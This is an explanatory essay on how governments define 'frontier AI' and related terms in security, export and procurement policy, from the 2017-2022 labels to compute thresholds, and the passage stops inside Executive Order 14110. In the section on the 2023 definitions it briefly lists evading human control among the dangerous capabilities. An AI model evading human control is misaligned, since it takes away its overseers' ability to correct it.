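# How governments define "frontier AI" and related terms in security and procurement policy

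## What an official definition does, and what engineers mean by "frontier"

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, work through scientific problems and do long office tasks. Engineers use the term loosely. Governments began using it in 2023, and it now appears in security strategies, export rules and military purchasing orders, alongside older labels such as "emerging", "next-generation" and "cutting-edge" AI. Only some of these documents contain a precise definition, which a company can use to work out whether it needs a licence or must report to the government.

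In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, signed on 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump told the US military and intelligence agencies to make "the most advanced frontier models" broadly available to their staff "without delay". He gave them 120 days to rework their purchasing so that they could take on "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". Section 6 contains eleven definitions, including "steerability" and "chain of command", but it doesn't define "frontier" or "advanced". Purchasing officers therefore have to look elsewhere to find out which models the president meant, and first place in one closely watched public ranking changed hands twice before the 120 days were up.

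### Words that bind and words that describe

A definition in a legal text is operative when somebody's duties depend on it. If a rule requires a licence to send a "frontier model" abroad, the definition of that term determines who has to apply. Descriptive language has no such effect. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum, officials promised troops and intelligence staff "the most advanced, secure, and reliable AI systems", but removing those adjectives would not change anyone's obligations.

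The phrase in the memorandum falls somewhere between the two. It is part of an order, so the agencies have a duty to follow it, but the order leaves the term undefined and they decide for themselves what fulfils it. The only hint is in the sentence about purchasing, which aims to close the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can use. On that reading, "most advanced" means roughly "no worse than what anyone can buy".

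This vagueness does limited harm in a procurement order, where the buyer uses judgement and a bad guess means getting a second-best model. It does much more harm in a reporting duty or an export ban, where a company faces penalties and has to know whether the rule applies before it trains or releases a model. Numerical definitions appear mostly in these two kinds of rule.

How much a definition can do also depends on the kind of document that contains it. In the United States the main kinds, in rough order of legal force, are these:

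1. **Statute.** Congress passes it, and it binds companies, agencies and the president. Only Congress can rewrite it.
2. **Regulation.** An agency writes it under a power that a statute grants. It binds companies and can carry penalties. Export controls on chips and models take this form.
3. **Executive order.** The president instructs the executive branch. An order reaches companies directly only where a statute already gives the president power over them, and the next president can revoke it in a day.
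4. **Presidential memorandum.** This works much like an executive order. The differences lie mostly in form and publication, and national security memoranda often have secret parts.
5. **Contract.** It binds only the parties who sign it, but the government can put terms into it that no statute imposes.
6. **Strategy.** It sets out aims and creates no duties for companies.

Recent history shows the weakness of the third and fourth. In January 2025 President Trump told officials to review everything that agencies had done under President Biden's revoked 2023 order on AI, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy (Federal Register, 2025). The June 2026 memorandum likewise replaced one of Biden's. A definition in a presidential document may therefore last only as long as the administration that wrote it, which also puts rules that borrow the definition at risk.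 Under Section 7, the June memorandum also gives private parties no rights they could enforce in court, so a supplier could not rely on it to sue an agency that judged its model not advanced enough.

The order of the list doesn't reliably show practical effect, though. In the same memorandum, Trump told agencies to make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can switch off or alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This instruction is addressed to officials, and it binds a company only once an official writes it into a contract that the company signs.

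### The statutory definition of AI, and three test cases

Congress defined "artificial intelligence" itself in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and the definition now appears in the U.S. Code's *§ 9401. Definitions* (2022), at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). The January 2025 order and the June 2026 memorandum both adopt it by reference. It covers a "machine-based" system that can, for objectives that people have set, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A second sentence says that such systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to "formulate options for information or action".

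Three models make useful test cases for this and any other official definition. One is Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model from the US company Anthropic, meaning customers send it requests over the internet and never hold a copy. The page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks it first of 74 with a score of 65.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as "3T-class", meaning that it has about three trillion learned numbers. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot has put those numbers on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, so that others can run the model independently.

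The last of the three is a hypothetical small image-recognition model that guides a drone. It picks out a vehicle in camera frames and sends steering corrections to the motors. It cannot generate text, and it runs on a cheap chip inside the drone.

All three are artificial intelligence under the statute. The drone's model perhaps fits best, since it perceives a real environment and makes decisions that affect it. The other two qualify because their answers include predictions and recommendations. An ordinary spam filter qualifies too. The Technology Policy Institute, in *We Need a New Definition of AI*, argued that a new definition is needed but judged the wording appropriate to the act's purpose, which was to coordinate and promote the use of AI across government. A broad definition does no harm in a law of that kind, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants to license exports of Claude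 Fable 5.2 without also covering spam filters.

Other general definitions run into the same difficulty. The definition in the OECD's recommendation on AI has nearly the same wording as the US statute, as Aspen Digital's collection of definitions shows. Congress wrote another for its yearly defence policy act. That definition, reproduced in Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, begins with any artificial system that performs tasks under "varying and unpredictable" circumstances, which again describes a drone at least as well as a chatbot. Because these definitions are so broad, governments have looked for narrower terms.

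### What engineers mean

Engineers have several words for what is new or good in AI, and policy documents tend to blur them. "State of the art" means the best result so far on one particular task. A drone's model could be state of the art at spotting vehicles from the air and useless at everything else. "Foundation model", a term that Stanford researchers introduced in 2021, means a model that a developer trains on broad data and others then adapt to many tasks. The term implies no rank, so a foundation model from 2021 is still a foundation model, however far it has fallen behind.

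"Frontier" implies that a model ranks near the top across many tasks, but only for the time being. Nobody decides which models qualify, and engineers have never agreed how far behind the leader a model can be and still count as frontier.

People usually judge which models are at the frontier at a given time by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks into its Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). One of the nine consists of 132 programming tasks from real projects, and a model passes a task if the project's maintainers would accept its change.

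In mid-November 2026 the leaders on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index were Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 61, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. The top three scores come from Claude Fable 5.2's own page and from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The size of the frontier depends on how far behind the leader a model can be and still count, and engineering practice doesn't favour a five-point margin over a ten-point one. That week the frontier had four members, including the leader, with a five-point margin and at least eight with a ten-point margin.

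The group of leading models changes fast. In January the top three were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, within two points of one another, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. By autumn none of them was near the top. On 24 July Claude Opus 5 passed Claude Fable 5 by one point, which Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) describes as effectively a tie. By 1 September Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead, with what Artificial Analysis (2026) called the highest score it had measured. Claude Opus 5.5 led in late October, then Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead, and then Claude Fable 5.2.

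The ranking of developers also changes, though less often than the ranking of models. On 3 September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) placed Google's best model tenth. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among developers, behind two Chinese ones. Eight weeks later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first. An agency that had listed the leading suppliers in early September might well have left Google off. It also might not have been able to buy Gemini 4 Carbon, because Google had opened the model only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). If "most advanced" in the June memorandum covers only publicly available models, Gemini 4 Carbon did not qualify on 28 October, even though it ranked first.

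Some of the movement comes from changes to the index itself. On 23 October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the Chinese model had scored 55 on the index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index that added two tests, revised three and dropped three. On this version, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, twelve points behind the leader. It did worst on scientific work and very hard exam questions, but it had the best score of any model on one of the nine tests, which measures how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Six models led at least one test each.

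Scores also change over time. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 points on 1 September and 53 by 23 October, because Artificial Analysis had revised its methods in between. A law with a cut-off at 60 points would have covered the model in September but not in late October.

A different tester can also rank a different model first. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, in first place, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and biology. They deliberately left out government work. A defence ministry could fairly ask whether either ranking describes what it needs.

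### Compute, weights and distillation

Because rankings are so unstable, many policymakers have looked for a more stable measure. They usually choose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It grows with the size of the model and the amount of training data. Developers can estimate it before training starts, unlike test scores, and more compute has generally produced more capable models.

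The link between training compute and capability is loose, however. In August 2026, Willison (2026) pointed to Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters that scored 52 on the version of the index then in use. Two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters scored 53. Training compute also depends on the amount of training data, so a small model can still use a lot of it, but a size gap this wide is a reason for caution about inferring capability from a count of operations. Kimi K3.1 Pro raises a separate problem of what to count. Moonshot made it by giving an earlier model, Kimi K3, a great deal of further training, and whether the new model's total includes the original training run depends on how the rule is worded.

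The learned numbers are called weights, and whoever holds them can run the model. In practice, the first two test cases differ in who can hold the weights. Anthropic keeps the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 to itself, so it can refuse a customer or withdraw the model, and a government can order it to do either. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and governments can't recover the downloaded copies by passing a later rule.

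Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's abilities without the expense of repeating its training, so it can be more capable than its own training compute suggests. In the June memorandum, Trump listed "malicious distillation attacks" among the threats that agencies should help US companies protect their technology against.

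### Four ways to draw the line

A government can define a narrower term than "artificial intelligence" in four basic ways. It can set a threshold for training compute, compare models with the best existing ones, test for a particular ability, or let an official decide. Definitions often combine these methods, which differ most in what must be measured and who can measure it.

A compute threshold requires someone to count operations, and the developer has the records. The government can check the developer's count against what it knows about the developer's chips and electricity use, but mostly it has to trust the figure. The advantage for companies is that they can find out early and privately whether a model meets the threshold. The drone's model would fall far below any such threshold, no matter how dangerous the drone was.

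A relative definition requires an up-to-date list of the leading models, a test to rank them by and a limit on how far a model can fall behind the leader. It keeps up with the technology without new legislation every year, but what it covers also changes with the test. A rule that covered every model within five points of the leader on the Intelligence Index would have included Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October but not on 27 October. The drone's model would never be considered, because the index consists mainly of written tasks in English and Artificial Analysis tests visual reasoning separately.

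Under a capability threshold, the government picks an ability it cares about, such as breaking into computer networks, and sets a pass mark that applies whatever the model's size or rank. This method could cover the drone if the ability were recognising targets. It needs skilled testers who have access to the model and agree on how hard to push it. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task, so a tester on a tight budget may badly underestimate what a determined user will get from the model.

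Developers can also train a model to stay below a capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. A regulator may want developers to do this. But when the weights are open, someone else may be able to train the skill back in, and the original test result would then not apply to the model an attacker is using.

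Under definition by designation, a named official decides which models the rules cover. Three days before the June memorandum, Trump signed an executive order with a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models (Fudan University, 2026). Under that order, the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, designates the models that count as "covered". Designation is quick and can include models that a formula would miss, and the official may rely on tests, secret intelligence or both. But developers cannot tell from the text alone whether the rules apply to a model, and have to wait for the official to decide.

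## "Emerging" and "next-generation" AI in security policy, 2017 to 2022

Before 2023, governments mostly called advanced AI "new-generation", "next-generation", "emerging" or "disruptive". These labels covered whole fields of research, and officials used them mainly to direct funding and attention. The United States also tried to base export controls on one of them. Between 2018 and 2022, that effort produced one control on AI software, which covered tools for training models to find objects in images of the earth's surface.

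### China's "new generation" plan

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. English translations render the Chinese phrase *xin yi dai* as either "new generation" or "next generation". *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) first gave the plan's title as "Next Generation" and changed it to "New Generation" a year later, but still uses "next-generation" in the body. In writing about China, the two phrases can be treated as equivalent.

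The State Council came closest to a definition in the opening pages of its AI development plan. It wrote that after sixty years, AI had entered a new stage, with features such as deep learning, human-machine collaboration, swarm intelligence and autonomous control. Wang Zhigang, then vice minister of science and technology, gave much the same account in Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), and credited the change to the internet, big data, supercomputers and neuroscience.

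These themes are too broad to distinguish one model from another. The plan lists eight areas of basic theory and eight of general technology, including chips, virtual reality and natural language processing. It also covers smart watches, farm equipment and court records. It gives no date or performance level that separates the new generation from the old one. Kimi K3.1 Pro and a face-recognition program from 2018 both belong to the field the plan describes, and the drone's model fits under "autonomous unmanned systems".

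This looseness was useful for a research programme. The State Council finished its text on 8 July 2017, less than a month after researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Nobody drafting the plan could have known how important transformers would become, but the plan still covered Chinese work on them because language processing was on the list.

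The plan's dated goals concern China's standing and the size of its industry:

| Year | Standing to reach | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

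Regulation also has target dates, with the first ethical norms due by 2020 and the first AI laws by 2025. An official could check most of these targets after deciding which companies count as AI companies, but none of them would help the official decide whether a given model was "new generation".

The term did identify a programme. The State Council described its research funding as "1 + N", meaning one new large project on AI theory and common technologies, plus a number of existing research schemes that would give AI more support. It put an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge of carrying out the plan. In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology used the same label for a three-year industrial plan. Triolo and Kania translated that plan into English in *Translation*.

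The plan's section on military-civilian integration draws no boundary between civilian and military models, so a foreign export official couldn't use it to work out which Chinese buyers to refuse. The State Council wanted universities, companies, research institutes and military manufacturers to set up regular channels of communication and move AI technology in both directions, and it wanted civilian and military researchers to share platforms. It named command and decision-making, defence equipment and "military deduction" (wargaming) as uses for new-generation AI.

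### One US law, with one term defined and two left open

In August 2018 President Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019, the yearly US defence policy law. It contains a definition of AI and an unrelated new power over "emerging and foundational technologies".

The definition is in section 238(g). A system or technique counts as AI if it fits any one of five descriptions:

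1. It performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or it learns from experience and improves with data.
2. It solves tasks that call for human-like perception, thinking, planning, learning, communication or physical action.
3. It is designed to think or act like a human. Neural networks are one of the examples.
4. It is a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task.
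5. It is designed to act rationally, as a software agent or robot does when it pursues goals by perceiving, planning and acting.

All three test cases meet the definition in several ways. The mention of neural networks would probably cover them by itself, since it sets no minimum size. Congress wrote the definition only for section 238, which required the Defense Department to coordinate its AI work under a senior official. A broad definition suited that coordinating purpose, as it did in the 2020 act. In December 2020 Trump used the definition as a reference point for an executive order on AI in civilian agencies, which mainly aimed to list the AI those agencies had and set principles for its use.

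Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. 4817), which Congress passed as part of the same law, provides the power over emerging technologies. It requires the president to run a continuing process, across several departments, to identify technologies that are essential to national security and don't already fall into certain other legal categories of critical technology, such as weapons and nuclear equipment. Neither condition depends on how new or advanced a technology is.

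Officials also have to weigh how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread. The public must get a chance to comment. Once the process has identified a technology, the Commerce Department must control it, and at a minimum must require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including those under only an arms embargo, such as China. Commerce may make exceptions, for example for finished products that a company sells to its customers generally, but putting "neural networks" on the list would still have been a drastic step.

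The terms "emerging" and "foundational" already had distinct meanings, but Congress put neither meaning into the statute. *David Hanke Testimony* (Hanke, 2021) describes "foundational" technologies as mature and well understood. The export control system had already downgraded them as less sensitive, but US companies still had know-how in them that mattered for security. "Emerging" described technologies early in their development.

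### From fourteen categories to one piece of software

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses, was responsible for identifying emerging technologies. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) listed fourteen "representative" categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. The AI category had eleven entries, including neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition, machine translation, game-playing programs, deepfakes, AI chips and AI cloud services.

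The drone's model would come under computer vision. Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would come under neural networks and language processing, as would phone keyboards that predict the next word. The list was a request for advice, open for thirty days, and imposed no new licence requirements. Officials first asked how to define "emerging technology". They also promised not to restrict fundamental research.

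The one AI control followed fourteen months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used for recognising images. The software had to do all of these things:

1. Give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore.
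2. Adjust the examples of the target for scale, colour and rotation.
3. Train the network on both sets of examples.
4. Use the trained network to find the objects, by matching their rotational pattern.

Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The legal definition was very clear because it described something close to a single kind of product. A company could check its product against the four conditions without counting operations or consulting a ranking. The drone's model falls outside the definition because it is the output of such a tool and has no training function or graphical interface of its own. A developer who marked the images in one program and trained the network in another would have had a fair argument that neither program needed a licence.

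The control was also temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security used a holding category for items it wants to restrict at once, where a classification lasts one year. It can extend the classification twice, but only if the government has asked its partners abroad to adopt the same control. The United States took its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. The group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2021 it had too little time to discuss the proposal, according to the Bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). The second extension ran to 6 January 2023.

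The official table, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still gave that end date when it was updated in January 2025, as does a June 2026 copy, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*. Unless the Bureau moved the software to another entry, it fell in January 2023 into the residual category, EAR99, which covers items that can be exported to most countries without a licence. The software's presence in the table is weak evidence that its classification is still in force, because the table also lists an epoxy whose classification was due to end in 2016.

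### Why so few controls came of it

In June 2021, *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof 2021), a study from Congress's advisers on China, criticized the Bureau for a "significant delay" in listing the technologies and for its unclear method. The Bureau had never confirmed that the image-analysis control belonged to its emerging technologies list. It had done even less on foundational technologies, according to passages from the study that appeared in WorldECR under the same title.

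In May 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained why it would stop sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational". The explanation appeared in *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposal to control four poisons found in marine life. The Bureau wrote that the sorting had sometimes delayed controls. The two categories overlapped, because an improvement that one company already has in production may still be in development at its competitors. The four poisons, for example, occur in nature, so they are hardly emerging, but new methods had made them easier to isolate and purify. The Bureau would now call technologies in either category "Section 1758 technologies". It noted elsewhere that the law attached the same consequences to both terms. The controls on the poisons became final in January 2023, with the Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021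 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023).

The difficulty of defining "emerging" and "foundational" can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Bureau controlled many other technologies under section 1758 without defining either word. In August 2022 it added two semiconductor materials, a type of chip design software and a combustion technology for gas turbines, all listed in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies*. Engineers can specify each of these by its material or its function. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had also agreed to control them the previous December, so American exporters wouldn't be the only ones restricted.

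AI had neither advantage. The term "neural networks" covered phone software and hospital scanners as well as military systems, and there was no accepted measure for picking out the ones that mattered. The factors in the statute also weighed against a control. The State Council's 2017 plan had described China as leading the world in voice and visual recognition, and as second in AI papers and patents. Speech recognition and computer vision were both on the Commerce Department's list. Even if the State Council was exaggerating a little, an American licence requirement would not have kept either technology out of China. It would also have done some harm at home. NSCAI (2021), a commission that Congress had set up to advise on AI and national security, saw "substantial challenges" in protecting dual-use AI without hindering trade and open research. These obstacles probably mattered more than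 the vocabulary, since changing the terms would not have removed them.

The category was more useful for screening foreign investment. Any technology identified under section 1758 automatically becomes a "critical technology" for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which can review foreign stakes in American companies. After the 2020 control, the law firm White & Case explained that investors in critical technologies sometimes have to notify the committee in advance. Some lawmakers feared that the committee wouldn't know what to look for without a proper list. Trade lawyers disagreed, telling Export Compliance Daily (2021) that the committee was still catching unreported deals, especially in semiconductors.

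The lawyers' account is plausible because CFIUS reviews one deal at a time and can question the parties. It can therefore manage with a vague idea of what is sensitive, while an exporter needs a clear one.

CustomsMobile's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* shows that Section 1758 was still in force in April 2026. A division of the Bureau of Industry and Security assesses the maturity, supply chains and foreign availability of candidate technologies. For AI, however, the Commerce Department turned to controls on chips in October 2022.

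### The White House lists and NATO's category

The White House published its own list in October 2020, in the National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies. AI was one of twenty fields on the list, alongside others such as agriculture, space and medical technology. The list covered technologies that the National Security Council had judged critical, or potentially critical, to American military, intelligence or economic advantage. The strategy defined these technologies by designating whole fields, and designation carried no licensing or reporting duty.

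An update in February 2022 divided the fields into subfields. It listed seven for AI, including "next-generation AI", which it did not explain. It also listed deep learning and reinforcement learning, which are methods for training models, so a reader could not tell whether a new deep learning system belonged under "deep learning", "next-generation AI" or both. The next edition, in February 2024, dropped the phrase and included entries for foundation models and generative AI.

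The confusion did little damage because nobody had to classify a model to use the list. The list described itself as a resource for later strategies and warned against reading it as a ranking of funding priorities. An agency planning research or training could start from it and add its own detail, but a company could not use it to determine whether it could sell a model abroad.

NATO uses the phrase "emerging and disruptive technologies". In a 2020 report on trends up to 2040, its research organisation defined emerging technologies as those it expected to mature by 2040 and that either were not yet in wide use or had unclear effects on defence. It defined disruptive technologies as those it expected to have a major effect on defence in the same period. Both definitions depend on forecasts about fields, which people can only check afterwards. Image recognition was already in wide use in 2020,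 so it could count as emerging only because its military effects were still uncertain.

In October 2021 NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy. It commits members to six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. These apply to every AI application that members develop or consider deploying, however simple or advanced. A drone's model therefore comes under the same principles as Claude Fable 5.2 would at a NATO headquarters. In 2021 allies also began setting up a one-billion-euro fund for start-ups working on the broader category of emerging and disruptive technologies.

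### A weapons rule based on function

The US Defense Department already had a rule that could apply to the drone. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from November 2012, before any of these labels caught on. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Neither definition mentions AI, so both apply whether the software is a neural network or a few hand-written rules.

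If the drone is armed, its classification under the directive depends on who chooses the vehicle to attack. The weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a truck on a screen and the model then keeps the truck in view and steers towards it. If the operator instead sends the drone to an area where the model finds a truck and attacks it without human approval, the weapon is autonomous. The model's weights and training compute could be identical in both cases. An unarmed drone that only films the truck isn't a weapon, so the directive doesn't cover it.

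Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Most new autonomous weapons must also pass a review by senior officials before formal development begins and another before the armed forces field them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews, as are some defensive systems under human supervision, such as those that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles.

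In January 2023 the department revised the directive and kept this structure. The revision added that weapons using AI must follow the department's ethical principles for AI, but it still defined an autonomous weapon by whether it selects and engages targets. The directive would apply the same test to a large language model inside a weapon as to the drone's small model, and it would not apply to Claude Fable 5.2 drafting supply reports in an office.

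Such a rule doesn't go out of date when models improve, and it covers a dangerous system that a compute threshold would miss. But it applies only to the Defense Department, and only when a weapon is involved. The directive would not require a review if the developer of the drone's model sold the same weights to a company that counts parked cars, or posted them online for anyone to download.

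## "Frontier AI" enters policy and is tied to training compute, from 2023

"Frontier AI" described individual models, whereas the labels used before 2023 described whole fields of research. The people who brought the term into policy wanted governments to regulate these models. Within a little over two years, lawmakers in Europe, the United States and South Korea had passed binding rules for them. Lawmakers mostly used a training-compute threshold to decide which models the rules covered, because existing definitions were too loose to enforce.

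### Four definitions from 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gave an influential early definition. The white paper had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples of such capabilities were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks, spreading disinformation tailored to each reader, and evading human control.

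The authors used the word "could" because they wanted developers to assess a model's risks before anyone knew what it was able to do. They didn't think any model then in use was that dangerous, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might be. They left out narrow models, even harmful ones. For example, they thought a model that searches for toxic molecules would be better covered by separate rules. The drone's model is also narrow, so it falls outside their definition.

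They also saw the definition's main drawback, which is that a regulator has to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Some of them preferred to define the frontier by novelty, for instance as models trained with more compute than any already in use. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulation.

On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, announced in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023). They defined frontier models as large-scale models that can do a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The definition does not require a model to be dangerous. Taken literally, it also covers a model only until release, when the model becomes one of the existing ones. That hardly mattered for the companies' purpose, which was to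 decide who could join.

In the spring of the same year, the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce. It renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, which moved the emphasis from a type of model to the leading models. For its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November, the government adopted a definition published in *Frontier AI*, its discussion paper on capabilities and risks. The definition covered highly capable general-purpose models that could "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In a companion paper, the Government Office for Science called this "the government's chosen definition".

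The discussion paper was mostly about risk, but it defined frontier AI only by performance. The definition excluded powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the EU then included some of these systems in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which kept the British wording and added "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm".

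| Definition | Performance required | Is danger part of it? | Narrow models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | "Highly capable" | Yes, as a possibility | Excluded |
| OpenAI and partners, for the Forum | Better than the best existing models | No | Excluded |
| UK government, discussion paper | As good as today's best, or better | No | Excluded |
| UK government, Bletchley Declaration | As good as today's best, or better | Only for narrow models | Included if relevant and potentially harmful |

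The drone's model is most likely to count as frontier AI under the Bletchley wording, since a model that finds targets could plainly cause harm. But the wording seems to require that even narrow models match the capabilities of "today's most advanced models", and it is hard to say how a vehicle detector's capabilities could match a chatbot's.

The word "today's" is also ambiguous. If it means November 2023, almost every serious general-purpose model released since is frontier AI, including small ones that people run on their own computers. If it means the day someone applies the definition, strictly only the most capable model and any that match it qualify. In late November 2026, the most capable model was Claude Fable 5.2 on one ranking and GPT-6.2 Astra on another.

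None of this had to be settled in 2023, because the declaration created no duties for companies. It did help create an institution focused on frontier AI. The UK government told Parliament that it had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, which would test models for safety. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute could choose which models to examine, so a loose definition was enough.

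### Counting operations

A definition based on scores or dangerous abilities won't work for duties that begin during development, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. This was the main reason for turning to compute. In an appendix on possible legal definitions, Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 FLOP as an example. They liked that a compute threshold was simple and objective, and that a developer could predict whether a model would cross it. Training at that scale also cost roughly $100 million or more at the time, so any company that crossed the threshold could probably afford to comply. However, they made no definite recommendation and found none of the options fully satisfying.

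Anyone who knows the size of a language model and of its training data can estimate the compute with a short formula:

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the weights), and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction takes about four.

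Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, from the end of the same year, on 14.8 trillion. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

| Model | N | D | C | Over 10^25 (EU)? | Over 10^26 (US)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
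| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |

Training Llama took more than eleven times as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters in total and did at least as well on many tests. Mistakenly using all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters to estimate its training compute would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

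For 2026 models, the inputs are harder to find. Anthropic does not disclose the size of its models or training data, so outsiders can't calculate the training compute of Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters in total. If it uses about 5.5 percent of them per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, and Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, its training compute was about 3 × 10^25 operations. Both the percentage and the token count are guesses. If they are right, the model is over the EU threshold but would have needed more than 100 trillion tokens to cross the American one.

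The formula also covers only ordinary training on a fixed body of text. Developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. They have to count the operations used in reinforcement learning separately, so the formula tends to underestimate the compute used to train recent models.

### Executive Order 14110

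President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit began. The text in the Federal Register (2023) doesn't define "frontier" at all. Its term is "dual-use foundation model", which has to meet all of these conditions:

1. The developer trained it on broad data, generally with self-supervision (learning by predicting parts of the data).
2. It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
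3. People can apply it across a wide range of contexts.
4. It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

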